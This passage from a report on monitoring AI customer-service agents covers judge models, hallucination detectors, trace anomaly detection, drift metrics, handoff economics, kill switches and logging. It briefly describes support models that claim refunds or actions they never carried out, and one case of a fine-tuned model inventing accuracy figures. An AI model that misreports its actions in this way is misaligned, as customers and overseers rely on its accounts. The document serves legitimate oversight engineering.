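Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, instead trained a detector at ByteDance on the company's own customer-service conversations. They built the training data in rounds:

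1. The current detector labels a reply as hallucinated or not.
2. If the label is "not hallucinated," strong general models check it. The researchers keep the reply as a good example if these models agree and discard it otherwise.
3. If the label is "hallucinated," a person checks it. A confirmed case gets a written reason, and a false alarm becomes a "hard" example of a good reply.
4. The researchers retrain the detector on the result and repeat.

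The detector covers made-up facts, replies that misapply a correct document, and replies that don't address the customer's question. One weakness of the procedure is that if the detector and the general models all miss a hallucination, no person sees it and it enters the training data as a good reply.

The detector was right on 82.6% of 5,000 cases labeled by experts. The share of its flags that are correct also depends on how common bad replies are. ByteDance's daily manual checks after launch found hallucinations in under 10% of conversations. If the detector is equally accurate on good and bad replies, about one flag in three would be correct at a 10% rate. With the same accuracy at the invented retailer, it would catch 413 of the week's 500 serious errors but also raise about 17,300 false alarms, so about one flag in 43 would be correct.

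### Giving a judge model its criteria

A judge model can check for almost anything its criteria can describe, and it usually gives a reason for its verdict. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) includes a full set of judge instructions. The judge first picks an outcome, such as success, partial success, failure or a correct handoff. It then scores the support model from 1 to 5 on following the required steps in order, on refusing forbidden requests and protecting private data, and on communicating clearly. A separate yes-or-no field records whether the support model claimed to have taken an action without a successful tool call.

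The same instructions tell the judge to consider only the information that the support model could see. This rule is fair for comparing models, but under it the 60-day answer gets full marks. A company that wants to find wrong answers also has to give the judge the current policy.

### Building and validating a judge

Sierra's *Who monitors the monitors?* (May 2026) describes how one vendor builds its judges, which it calls monitors. Sierra sells support agents to companies, and its monitors review every conversation for problems such as repetitive answers, growing frustration and false transfers. (It also has "supervisors," which correct replies while the customer waits.)

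The team first defines the behavior precisely and picks examples by hand from real conversations. Several language models then apply the definition, and the team compares their labels with its own. A disagreement often means the definition is too broad, too narrow or missing context. The team adds the difficult cases to its training and test sets and repeats the process until the models' labels agree consistently. Each flag comes with a reason, so a reviewer can decide whether to act on it.

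Sierra's example is a customer who asks where her order is. The agent twice requests an order number that she says she has already given, and she asks to return the item instead. She doesn't swear or complain outright, and she says "please," so a search for angry words would find nothing. This account comes from the vendor itself, which publishes no error rates, so nobody outside the company can tell how often its monitors are right.

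Nubank, a bank with over 100 million customers, has published numbers for a similar process. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes judges for an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. Three analysts labeled each conversation and explained their decisions, and the majority label was used. The judges started with short handwritten instructions. The researchers then used a stronger model to generate new wording based on the judges' mistakes and the analysts' explanations, and an automatic search kept the versions that worked best. They held back 30% of the conversations for the final test.

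| What the judge checks | Accuracy of always giving the more common answer | Handwritten instructions | Revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in reissuing a card | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Checking the customer's input | 78% | 69% | 89% |
| Checking delivery data | 57% | 58% | 73% |
| Concise replies | 51% | 74% | 77% |

The handwritten instructions for checking customer input were worse than no judge at all, and those for delivery data were barely better. Finding this out required labelled conversations. The revised judge's 89% accuracy is uncertain because that set had only 90 conversations, 27 of which were used for the final test. The judge got 24 of those right, while always giving the most common answer would have got 21 right.

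Accuracy can make a poor judge look good when failures are rare, so many researchers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a reviewer marks 10 of 100 conversations as bad. A judge that approves everything agrees with her 90% of the time, but chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. Another judge flags 10 conversations, including 5 of hers. It also agrees with her 90% of the time, but chance agreement is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, but people don't reach that either. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which compared 54 models with human graders, found an average kappa of 0.80 between two humans.

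Sierra's process relies partly on agreement between models, but Nubank's results show that such agreement can't replace human labels. On the card-reissue check, two versions of GPT-4.1 had a kappa of 0 under the handwritten instructions, because the smaller one gave the same verdict on every conversation. The revised instructions were clearer and raised their kappa to 0.75, and GPT-5 and o3 had a kappa of 0.95 under the same instructions. But the smaller GPT-4.1 still disagreed with the analysts in 18% of cases.

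A judge also needs a separate test for each criterion. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), people and two judge models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, scored 242 voice conversations about retail orders and phone service. On how efficiently the agent used its turns, the average human score was between 0.76 and 0.97 times the judges' score. On the safety of irreversible actions in the phone-service conversations, it was four to six times the judges' score. These are ratios of averages, so they don't show how often people and judges agreed on a particular conversation, but a gap that large means they weren't applying the same standard. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) points out that even close agreement doesn't prove that people and judges apply the same standard. A judge could match reviewers on "helpfulness" because it rewards long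 answers and the helpful ones happened to be long.

### A judge whose findings went nowhere

A judge can detect a problem that is never reported to anyone. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Software generated the test conversations, which included many difficult cases, and people read the full transcripts. In one batch, the readers found nine recurring problems, two of which the automatic quality gate had caught. In a batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, none of which the gate had caught.

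The judge had only three criteria: understanding the customer's intent, using the brand's voice and personalizing the reply. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or with confirming the order, and for 113 of those the judge marked down "brand voice" because no criterion covered such problems. The gate never read the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a hard-coded check. The paper's low catch rates therefore reflect the missing criteria and the disconnected gate more than what a language model can detect.

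Some defects were also harder for the judge to detect because they involved several turns. One customer asked what was in her cart, mentioned that she was allergic to dairy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. Judging the reply requires checking the items already in the cart against the allergy. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the judge the cart's contents before and after each turn, but they haven't tested this. Human review isn't complete either. When two people independently labeled 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on only 8.

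If a company knows a judge's error rates, it can correct the judge's estimate of how common failures are:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the share of good conversations that the judge leaves unflagged. Suppose a judge flags 3% of conversations, with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The corrected estimate of the share of bad conversations is 0.01 / 0.78, or about 1.3%. If the specificity is really 97%, the estimate drops to zero. When failures are rare, the correction therefore requires a very precise measurement of the judge's false-alarm rate. The correction is useless for a gate that flags nothing, such as the one for the coffee orders.

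### Intercom's Monitors

Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin, introduced a different design in March 2026. Each company chooses which conversations to examine, because there are too many for anyone to read them all. According to Intercom's *Announcing Monitors*, Fin had almost 8,000 business customers and resolved close to 2 million queries a week, with an average resolution rate of 67%.

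A company can routinely review a random sample of conversations, for example every week, to estimate how common failures are, and use targeted monitors to find more of them. The monitors select conversations using filters, such as topic, or a plain-language description, such as "the customer showed signs of financial vulnerability." A model and human reviewers then grade each selected conversation on a scorecard, each handling some of the criteria. A conversation that fails any criterion marked as critical scores zero overall.

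Before turning a monitor on, staff can try its description on real conversations and mark each result as right or wrong. This resembles Sierra's comparison with labels, except that each business runs its own test. Perrott strongly recommends this test in *How to create a Monitor*. But it is easy to skip, and a handful of examples provides little evidence about rare failures.

A conversation enters a monitor only if it has at least two messages from Fin and two from the customer. Each monitor evaluates a conversation only once, even if the customer reopens it later. As of June 2026, Intercom's *What is the difference between a Monitor and a Scorecard?* also stated that monitors could read only the transcript, not the help articles or the company's instructions. Tyrangiel, in *Monitors explained*, listed checks against the help articles as a planned feature.

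If the man with the wrong return deadline asks one question, gets one answer and leaves, his conversation is too short for any monitor to evaluate. If he also thanks Fin and gets a reply, the conversation is long enough, but nothing in the transcript looks wrong. When he writes back in the same conversation on day 45, the monitor doesn't evaluate it again.

### What customers do

Customers often react to a bad answer, and software can look for the reaction without knowing the right answer. In *The Rage Clicks of LLM apps*, Schäfer (2026) of Langfuse, a monitoring software company, recommends narrow yes-or-no detectors for this. Langfuse uses four on its own support agent, to look for customers who swear, disagree with an answer, ask for something outside the agent's scope or want more detail. Each detector is a judge model with a page of instructions. The disagreement detector flags "I don't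 see that option" and repeated questions that imply the first answer missed the point, but not neutral follow-ups or requests for a human.

Swearing is easy to detect and usually means that something went wrong, but as Schäfer notes, most frustrated people don't swear. Language models can detect some of the milder cases. In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024) compared a language model with the keyword rules in their deployed system. The model's F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, was 16% higher in relative terms.

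Models that rate customers' sentiment can still misjudge tone. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of Alibaba's customer service, found that a model and human annotators agreed well on sentiment, with a kappa of 0.82 on 500 samples. But the model rated one customer's message, "Hello, why can I not use the red envelopes?", as neutral because of the greeting, while the human rating was less neutral.

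A customer who leaves without replying is much harder to interpret, because she may have what she needs or may have given up. Her return is more informative, so software can link conversations by customer and order number and flag any order that comes up again within, say, seven days. If the kettle customer was told on Monday that her refund was on its way and asks about it again on Tuesday, someone should read Monday's conversation. The link fails if she phones instead and the phone system keeps separate records.

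None of these signals measures whether the model's answer was correct. A customer may swear because the model correctly refused a refund, and another may leave happy after the model gave them a deadline that was 30 days too late.

### Anomaly detectors on traces

A trace can look odd even when the conversation reads well. For example, the support model may have looked up the same order six times or used a tool unrelated to the question. An anomaly detector describes each trace with numbers, such as the count of steps and tools, the time taken and the amount of text processed, and flags traces with unusual values.

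Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, tested this at IBM with 16 such features. They used two systems, one that answered questions about the stock market and one that did research and writing. Each divided its work among several agents, and neither did customer service. The researchers counted a trace as anomalous if it left the path an expert had laid down, called any agent or tool more than once, or recorded an error. By that standard, over 60% of the traces were anomalous.

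| Method | What it learns from | Accuracy, stock market | Accuracy, research and writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Labeled normal and anomalous traces | 98% | 95% |
| SVDD | Normal traces only | 96% | 90% |
| K-means | Unlabeled traces | 85% | 83% |

SVDD draws a tight boundary around the normal traces and flags whatever falls outside it. It is the most practical of the three for a company that has many normal traces and few labeled failures.

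The high accuracy probably comes partly from the labels. The researchers counted any repeated call as an anomaly, and the numbers of steps and tools were among the most informative features, so the detectors could partly relearn the labeling rule. The rule would also be too strict for a shop, where a customer with two orders needs two lookups. The anomalies that both XGBoost and SVDD missed were mostly short traces in which the system took the wrong path without loops or errors. A support model that refunds the wrong order in the usual number of steps would produce a similar trace.

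A low base rate would reduce the share of correct flags here too. The published figures for SVDD on the stock-market test work out to 9 false alarms among 271 normal traces, or 3.3%. At that rate, the retailer would get about 3,300 false alarms a week. Even if SVDD caught 96% of the 500 serious errors, only about one flag in eight would be correct. Some of the false alarms would be unusual but correct conversations, like the hotel manager's return of 140 kettles.

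Other detectors use the order and content of an agent's steps. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports that standard anomaly detection didn't work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It instead uses a small model trained on sequences of steps, which is over 17 times faster than a judge model. *TrajAD* (2026) checks a trace while the agent is still working, so software can halt the agent before its next step.

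### Drift across all conversations

Some problems show up only when a company compares many conversations with many earlier ones, which is called drift detection. Software measures how far a distribution, such as the mix of topics, the judge's scores or the share of handoffs, has moved from a reference period. The size of conformal sets can also indicate drift.

One common measure is the population stability index:

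PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose the retailer sorts its 100,000 weekly conversations into four topics.

| Topic | Reference share | This week | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | 40% | 38% | 0.001 |
| Delivery | 30% | 28% | 0.001 |
| Accounts | 20% | 19% | 0.001 |
| Warranty | 10% | 15% | 0.020 |

The total is about 0.023. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable, so this week would raise no alarm, although the shop received 5,000 more warranty questions than usual. A test of statistical significance would raise too many alarms, because with 100,000 conversations even a trivial change is significant. It seems better to calculate the index for each week of the past year and look into any week that is higher than nearly all of them.

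The choice of reference period also matters. Suppose 8% of conversations normally end in a handoff, and the share rises by 0.1 percentage points every week. Chance alone moves the difference between two weeks by about 0.12 points, so a comparison with the previous week will usually miss the rise. After 20 weeks the share is 10%, and the difference from the original week is about 16 times the typical chance variation. However, a comparison with a fixed reference period also picks up seasonal changes, such as those between a shop's June and December conversations.

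Small faults are harder to detect from overall counts and averages. Suppose the support model starts telling owners of one new kettle that descaling it voids the warranty, and 20 of them demand a human. Weekly handoffs to humans rise from about 8,000 to 8,020, but chance alone moves that number by about 86. If a judge gives those 20 conversations a 1 instead of a 5, the average quality score across all 100,000 conversations falls by only 0.0008.

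The fault becomes obvious if the shop looks only at conversations about that kettle. Of 40 such conversations, about 3 would normally end in a handoff, but now 23 do. Gupta and colleagues give a lasting satisfaction gap in one group of customers as an example of a problem that live metrics can reveal but tests before release may miss. But the shop doesn't know in advance which group to look at. If it watches 2,000 products and sets each alarm so that a healthy product triggers it 1% of the time, it will get about 20 false alarms a week. Raising the threshold would remove most of them and still catch the kettle, but it could miss a product with only five conversations, two of which went wrong.

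## What the system can do during the conversation

Most of the detectors described so far deliver their results after the customer has left. During the conversation, the system has only a few seconds to detect a problem and act on it. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a support assistant at Airbnb that must deliver at least 90% of its replies within 10 seconds, including translation. In early March 2026, its median reply took 4.8 seconds, and the safety checks and final formatting typically took about 0.7 seconds.

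### Seven responses and when to use them

| Response | Signal that suits it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a clarifying question | The request fits several different tasks | A customer with two open orders writes "cancel it" |
| Retrieve again | The documents don't cover the question, or they conflict | The search for a faulty kettle finds only the hygiene article |
| Rewrite or block the answer | A fast check finds a broken rule or an unsupported claim | The model writes "I've refunded you" without a refund call |
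| Decline | The model is likely to be wrong and nobody at the shop would do better | A customer asks whether he would win a lawsuit against the courier |
| Require approval | The planned action is expensive or hard to undo | The model plans a $300 refund |
| Hand off | An employee would do better by more than the handoff costs, or the customer asks for a person | A customer disputes a delivery |
| Switch a feature off for everyone | The same failure appears in many conversations | The refund tool pays twice |

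Retrieving again helps only if the new search finds a better document. It probably wouldn't correct the 60-day answer, because a second search would bring up the old page again.

Blocking works only if the check finishes before the customer reads the text. Many chat windows display an answer word by word, so the company has to either hold the text back until the check is done, which adds delay, or accept that a customer may see a sentence disappear.

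Ordinary code can enforce some blocks completely. In Airbnb's previous system, one model both chose the action and wrote the reply. In a test on about 1,000 past messages, 2.14% of its replies offered an unavailable action. In the new system, a large model picks the action, a smaller model words the reply, and code rejects any action that isn't on the list for that conversation. On the same messages, none of the new system's replies offered an unavailable action. If the large model makes an invalid tool call or exceeds its limit of three steps, the system falls back on a cautious reply that can't start an action. These checks don't ensure that an available action is the right one for the customer.

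### Supervisors, and when stepping in backfires

Sierra, the vendor whose after-the-fact monitors appear above, also sells "supervisors" that work during the conversation. According to Sierra's *Confidence in every conversation*, they run in parallel with the support agent and review each response as the agent generates it. They check facts, enforce the client's policies, steer the conversation back when it goes off course and escalate to a human when necessary. Sierra publishes no figures on how much delay the supervisors add, how often they intervene or how often they intervene by mistake.

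Acting on an accurate warning can still do harm. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small critic model to predict whether an agent would fail its task, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks not used in its training. When the critic predicted failure, software either undid the agent's last step and let it try again or added a warning to its input. On research questions with several steps, the undo version cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38%, but it hardly affected another, GLM-4.7. Making the critic 23 times larger didn't improve its predictions.

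The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let p be the share of tasks that would fail without the critic, r the share of those failures that stepping in rescues, and d the share of would-be successes that it spoils. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

and stepping in helps only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In a household game where one agent failed 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d about 56%. The threshold was therefore about 82%, and the critic did help a little.

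At a support desk, by contrast, serious errors are rare. Suppose a supervisor at the retailer with 100,000 weekly conversations rescues half of the 500 that contain a serious error and spoils only 1% of the rest. It then rescues 250 conversations and spoils 995. The supervisor may still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are expensive and the ones it causes are only clumsy replies, but the retailer needs to measure both. Vasudev and colleagues suggest a pilot of 50 tasks. At the retailer's base rate, there is a 78% chance that 50 random conversations contain no serious error, so the pilot would also have to include known failures.

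These experiments didn't involve customer service, and changing a sentence in a reply probably disrupts an agent less than undoing its last action.

### When to decline and when to hand off

The classic rule for declining to answer dates from 1970 and is named after its author, Chow. Set the cost of a wrong answer at 1 and the cost of declining at c. Answering has an expected cost equal to the chance of being wrong, so the system should answer only if

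chance that the best answer is right ≥ 1 − c

If declining to answer is a fifth as bad as making an error, the system should answer when its answer is at least 80% likely to be correct. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is the same whether that probability is 88% or 96%. A confidence score therefore has to be accurate mainly around the threshold.

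Declining to answer helps more when the model is often wrong. Obeso and colleagues ran an experiment in which they stopped some answers midway. When nothing was stopped, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of a set of hard factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. A business whose model is nearly always right has much less to gain from declining and more good answers to lose.

Chow's rule gives declining a fixed price. A handoff doesn't have one, because the employee who takes over can also be wrong. Learning to defer, a method that takes this into account, looks for the policy with the lowest average cost, where each conversation costs

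(1 − h) × model's loss + h × (human's loss + handoff cost)

and h is 1 for a handoff and 0 otherwise. In words, the company pays for the model's mistakes in the conversations that the model keeps. In the others it pays for the employee's mistakes and time. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when only errors count, the best policy defers wherever the human is at least as likely as the model to be right. With a handoff cost, the human has to be better by more than that cost.

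Suppose a wrong answer costs the retailer $40, a handoff to an employee costs $6, and employees are wrong 2% of the time. A handoff then costs $6 + 0.02 × $40 = $6.80 on average. If the model's chance of error is p, letting it answer costs $40 × p on average, so a handoff is cheaper when p exceeds 6.80/40, or 17%. Under Chow's rule, with a fixed handoff cost of $6, the threshold would be 15%.

The 2% is only an average, though, and employees are much better at some questions than at others:

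| Question | Model's chance of error | Employee's chance of error | Cost if the model answers | Cost of a handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will this lid fit my 1994 kettle? | 50% | 45% | $20.00 | $24.00 |
| Where is the parcel marked "delivered"? | 25% | 2% | $10.00 | $6.80 |

The model is more uncertain about the lid than about the parcel, but the employee has no record of 1994 kettles either, so a handoff would waste $4. The shop would do better to decline to answer or ask the customer to measure the lid. It should hand off the parcel question, because the employee can phone the courier.

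A system that hands off its most uncertain cases gets both of these cases wrong if it can hand off only one. To do better, it needs to estimate the employee's accuracy as well as the model's. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the labels a classifier can choose from and train it on examples that include both the right answer and the human's answer. Learning to classify and defer together lets a small model use its limited capacity on the cases it will keep. The experiments covered images, chest X-rays and offensive language, not conversations. To use the method, a support desk would also have to grade its employees' answers.

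### What an overconfident score costs

All of this depends on the score matching the real chance of error, and the scores described earlier often don't. Suppose the model has a 25% chance of being wrong about the parcel but its score is 10%. The software compares an expected cost of $4 with $6.80 and lets the model answer. The real expected cost is $10, which is $3.20 more than the alternative.

If the score understates every chance of error by 15 percentage points, handoffs begin only when the real chance passes 32%. The shop then loses up to $6 on every conversation where the real chance is between 17% and 32%. Overstating the chance of error also costs money, because employees get work the model could have done. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that in a simple version of the problem, where handing off has a fixed cost, the expected cost rises with the size of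 the bias in either direction.

They also had eight models decide for themselves whether to act on a prediction or escalate it to a human. The models predicted such things as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each model received a hint stating how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. GPT-5-mini tended to act once the stated accuracy passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, tended to escalate until it reached about 91%. Neither size nor family explained the differences between models. Without the hint, in 66% of the combinations tested, the models behaved as if they were more accurate than they were.

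Stating the costs in the instructions helped some models. When a wrong prediction costs four times as much as an escalation, the model should escalate if its prediction is less than 75% likely to be right. Qwen3.5-9B made the correct choice 62% of the time without the costs, 64% with them, and 79% when it could also reason at length first. Fine-tuning it on worked calculations raised this to 100%, but without the accuracy hint, the fine-tuned model made up accuracy figures and chose correctly about 84% of the time.

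These models are no longer current, and newer ones may well do better. But comparing two costs takes one line of code, so there is little reason to leave it to a language model. Estimating the chance of error is the hard part, and real customer messages don't include a hint.

### Choosing a clarifying question

When the customer has the missing information, a question is usually cheaper than a handoff. One way to choose the question is by the information its answer should provide:

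expected gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the reply

Suppose a customer has ordered a kettle and a toaster and writes that she has changed her mind. She may want to return or cancel either one, and the model assigns equal probability to the four possibilities, so the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Asking "Is this about the kettle or the toaster?" leaves two possibilities whichever she answers, a gain of 0.69 nats. Asking "Do you want to return the kettle?" identifies her request if she says yes, but there is a three-in-four chance that she says no and leaves three possibilities, so the expected gain is only 0.56 nats.

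Lin and colleagues add that the best question is not always about what the model is most uncertain of. The model may be very uncertain about why the customer changed her mind, but if every reason leads to the same refund, asking only takes up her time.

A question should also be worth the customer's trouble. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) weighs how much a reply is expected to improve the outcome against the burden on the user. If the model is 60% sure that the customer wants a return and a wrong action costs $40, acting now has an expected cost of $16. The model should ask a question if it would settle the matter and its burden on the customer is valued at $1. At 98%, the expected cost of acting is only 80 cents, so the model should go ahead. If a wrong action cost only $2, the question wouldn't be worth asking even at 60%. A fixed confidence threshold can't adapt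 to these differences in stakes. In tests that included flight booking and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned thresholds.

The model can also ask an employee its question without handing over the conversation. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) calls this a "whisper." In its example, a customer has two active orders and mentions cancelling only one. The model sends an employee a short question with fixed options and a default in case no reply comes in time. The customer would know the answer better than the employee, so whispers seem more useful for questions about policy. The default should be the option easiest to reverse.

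### Acting before the refund goes out

The timing of an intervention matters much more when the model has tools than when it only writes text, because the model can correct a wrong answer in its next message but can't always undo an action. If the model cancels the wrong order and the last kettle in that color sells to someone else, an employee who takes over afterward can't restore the order, but a $6 handoff one message earlier would have saved the sale.

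Lin and colleagues compare this to an optimal stopping problem, in which waiting provides more evidence but risks an irreversible step. A fairly crude score that raises the alarm before the tool call can therefore be more useful than an accurate one that raises it afterward. They also point out that two conversations can be equally likely to fail even if a simple question would save one of them and the other can't be saved. The system should choose its response based on how much difference it would make, which the risk score alone doesn't measure.

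A check is best done just before each tool call that changes something. The system can look up an order even with a low confidence score, but it needs a high one to issue a refund. A company can also set permissions in advance, so that the model can look up any order and refund up to $50 but needs an employee's approval for larger refunds. These limits are crude, but they cap the damage even when the score is wrong.

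*ReDAct* (2026) proposes an intermediate step, in which a small, cheap model handles most actions and passes only the uncertain ones to a larger model. This avoids the wait for an employee. However, if the larger model is given the same outdated page, it will probably make the same mistake.

### Handoffs in live customer service

The most detailed measurements come from the Alibaba experiment in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. In August 2024, the company randomly assigned 647 customer-service workers on its Taobao marketplace to work with or without an AI agent. The agent handled standard requests while the worker watched and could take over. These requests made up less than a tenth of all chats. Software also forced a handoff if the request was beyond the agent's abilities or the customer became frustrated.

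Of the 11,069 AI chats analyzed, 65% eventually went to a human worker. The researchers compared each one with a similar chat that a worker had handled from the start.

| Reason for the handoff | Share of AI chats | Length of chat | Repeat contacts within 7 days | Rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software found the request too hard for the AI | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
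| Software detected frustration | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The worker stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No handoff | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

(The lengths here differ from the study's own percentages, which treat differences in logarithms as percentages. For chats without a handoff, for example, it gives a fall of 64.6%.)

The researchers conclude that handoffs should come early. The software tended to detect frustration late in the chat, and the workers who then took over wrote fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution, perhaps because they thought the chat was beyond saving. The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The researchers matched chats by the customer's first message, the type of problem and similar features, then grouped them by what happened later. The customers who became frustrated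 may simply have had harder problems than their matches, which would make any handoff look bad.

Airbnb's old system could write "an agent can help" without having decided to transfer anyone. In the new one, a handoff is a tool call, and the model that writes the reply can't promise one by itself. In a live test with 2,674 users, the share of replies offering a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, while the share of actual handoffs fell only from 8.56% to 8.20%, so most of the lost offers were probably unnecessary. However, the steady handoff rate doesn't show that the right customers reached a human, and the share of problems solved without one didn't change by a statistically significant amount. Airbnb always sends identity checks and safety-sensitive topics to a human, regardless of the model's judgment.

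A company can count both needless and missing handoffs with a test like the one in *SCOPE* (2026). The test checks whether the conversation warranted a handoff and whether the last reply made one. Giving the customer a phone number doesn't count as a handoff. If the two answers differ, the handoff was either needless or missing. The company should count the two mistakes separately, since at the retailer a needless handoff wastes about $6 and a missing one can cost $40.

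*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that an agent sorting urgent cases in a regulated business handed customers to humans with precision and recall above 90%. Its precision would be lower at a shop where fewer customers need a human.

A handoff also costs more when many customers are already waiting. Suppose one employee finishes a conversation every minute and each minute of waiting costs the shop 40 cents in goodwill. With 20 people in the queue, the next customer waits 20 minutes, which adds $8 to the cost of the handoff and brings it to $14.80. The handoff is then worthwhile only if the model's chance of error exceeds 37%, instead of 17% without the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold that changes with the queue in this way and also counts the extra delay for customers who arrive later. In simulations with mathematics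 and medical questions, accounting for the queue was essential when the experts fell behind but made no difference when they kept up.

Their system also has to learn how reliable the model is from the handoffs alone, because nobody checks the answers it lets through. A few lucky results can make a confidence level look safer than it is. The system then stops handing off cases at that level, so it gets no reviews that could correct the mistake. To prevent this, Saketos and colleagues use a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises as reviews come in. They assume that experts are always right, so the method would need adjusting for employees who err 2% of the time.

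### Switching a feature off for everyone

Some failures are too widespread to handle one conversation at a time. The retailer gets about 600 conversations an hour. If 8% of them end in a refund averaging $40, a software fault that pays each refund twice loses the retailer about $1,920 an hour. Switching off the refund tool and sending those 48 customers to employees costs $288 an hour. On average, this saves money once the chance that the fault is real exceeds 15%, so the retailer shouldn't wait for proof.

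The signal that trips the switch has to be fast, which rules out weekly drift reports. A simple counter, such as the total refunded in the past hour, can trip it at any time without anyone watching. The switch belongs in the company's software, where it removes the model's access to the refund tool. Telling the model not to make refunds is less reliable, because it may not follow the instruction.

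It also helps if staff can switch off or roll back one part of the system without the rest. Airbnb logs the planning model, the writing model, the tool calls and the final checks separately, so staff can roll back only the faulty part. It also kept its old system as a fallback while introducing the new one. A shop that can only turn off the whole support model will hesitate to do so, because all 600 customers an hour would then need an employee.

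Even a narrow shut-off sends 48 more people an hour to the queue. If the employees can't keep up, the threshold for every other handoff has to rise, and the model will answer some questions it would otherwise have passed to them.

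## Logging, sampling and reviewing flagged conversations

The slower half of the monitoring loop begins after a conversation ends and relies only on the trace. Staff may need to explain an answer weeks later, when the help pages, the instructions and even the model have changed. They also have to choose which of the week's 100,000 conversations to read.

### What a trace must contain

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a support model at Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan. A customer in Saudi Arabia had paid for desserts from one merchant, but the order never went through. The model replied about an older order from a different merchant. When the customer corrected it, the model acknowledged the correction but then showed a confirmation card that still listed the old order. The customer clicked "confirm," and the model eventually handed off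 the conversation without checking the right order.

According to the tool results, the software that identifies the order under discussion returned the old order three times, even after the correction. A reviewer who read only the text of the conversation would probably have thought the model careless and blamed it for everything.

| What the trace holds | A failure it can explain |
|---|---|
| The customer's messages and the exact input the model received | Software dropped an earlier message before the model could read it |
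| The model's output and what appeared on the customer's screen | A filter removed the sentence with the deadline |
| The text and version of each retrieved passage | The model answered from last year's returns page |
| Tool calls, with their arguments and results | The order lookup returned the wrong order |
| The versions of the model, its instructions and the shop's policy | Refund errors began the day the instructions changed |
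| Uncertainty scores and judge verdicts | A judge approved a wrong answer because it lacked the current policy |
| Any handoff, with its time and reason | The customer reached an employee only after asking three times |
| The outcome, such as a refund, a repeat contact or a complaint | The customer believed the answer and missed the deadline |

The log should contain the text of the returns page, not just a link to it. Once someone corrects the page, the link shows only the corrected version, and nobody can tell where the answer "60 days" came from.

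Logging the exact input matters because it can differ from the conversation on the customer's screen. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, stress-tested a gateway, software that passes requests between an application and several model providers. Sometimes two processes handled the same conversation at once. Each read the history, added a turn and saved the result, so whichever saved second overwrote the other's turn. The lost turns were missing from the model's input, even though every request returned the normal success code. Replies can also fail to reach the customer, as three did in another of Jiang and colleagues' cases.

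A jump in the failure rate may come from a new judge, so the logs should record how each verdict was produced. The production records in *Pioneer Agent* (2026) therefore include the judge's reasoning, model, instructions and criteria, along with any corrected answer, and a human verdict overrides the judge's.

These items usually come from several systems, and Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging among the barriers to monitoring. If every system logs the same ID for a given conversation, the records can be combined later.

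### What privacy rules and company policy remove

A complete trace contains names, addresses and anything else customers type, which can include card numbers and medical details. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits companies to the personal data they need for a stated purpose and lets them keep it only as long as that purpose requires. In many cases, customers can also demand its deletion. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, the law may forbid sharing activity logs without consent, and a company's promises to its business customers may also prevent it. Removing names doesn't always make the logs anonymous, because timestamps and details of what someone did can still identify them.

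Companies often respond by storing less. For their simulated tests, Jiang and colleagues keep reports with masked identities, statuses and references. They leave out raw prompts, full requests, order states, login credentials and sensitive customer identifiers. Reviewers can count failures from such reports but often lack the detail to explain them.

Blanking out every number in a logged conversation protects order numbers but also removes details such as "60 days." It also hides swapped digits. If a customer gives order 48213 and the model looks up 48231, the reviewer sees two blanks. Replacing each distinct order number with its own code, such as ORDER-A and ORDER-B, keeps the mismatch visible. Using the same code for a customer across conversations also lets software link repeat contacts.

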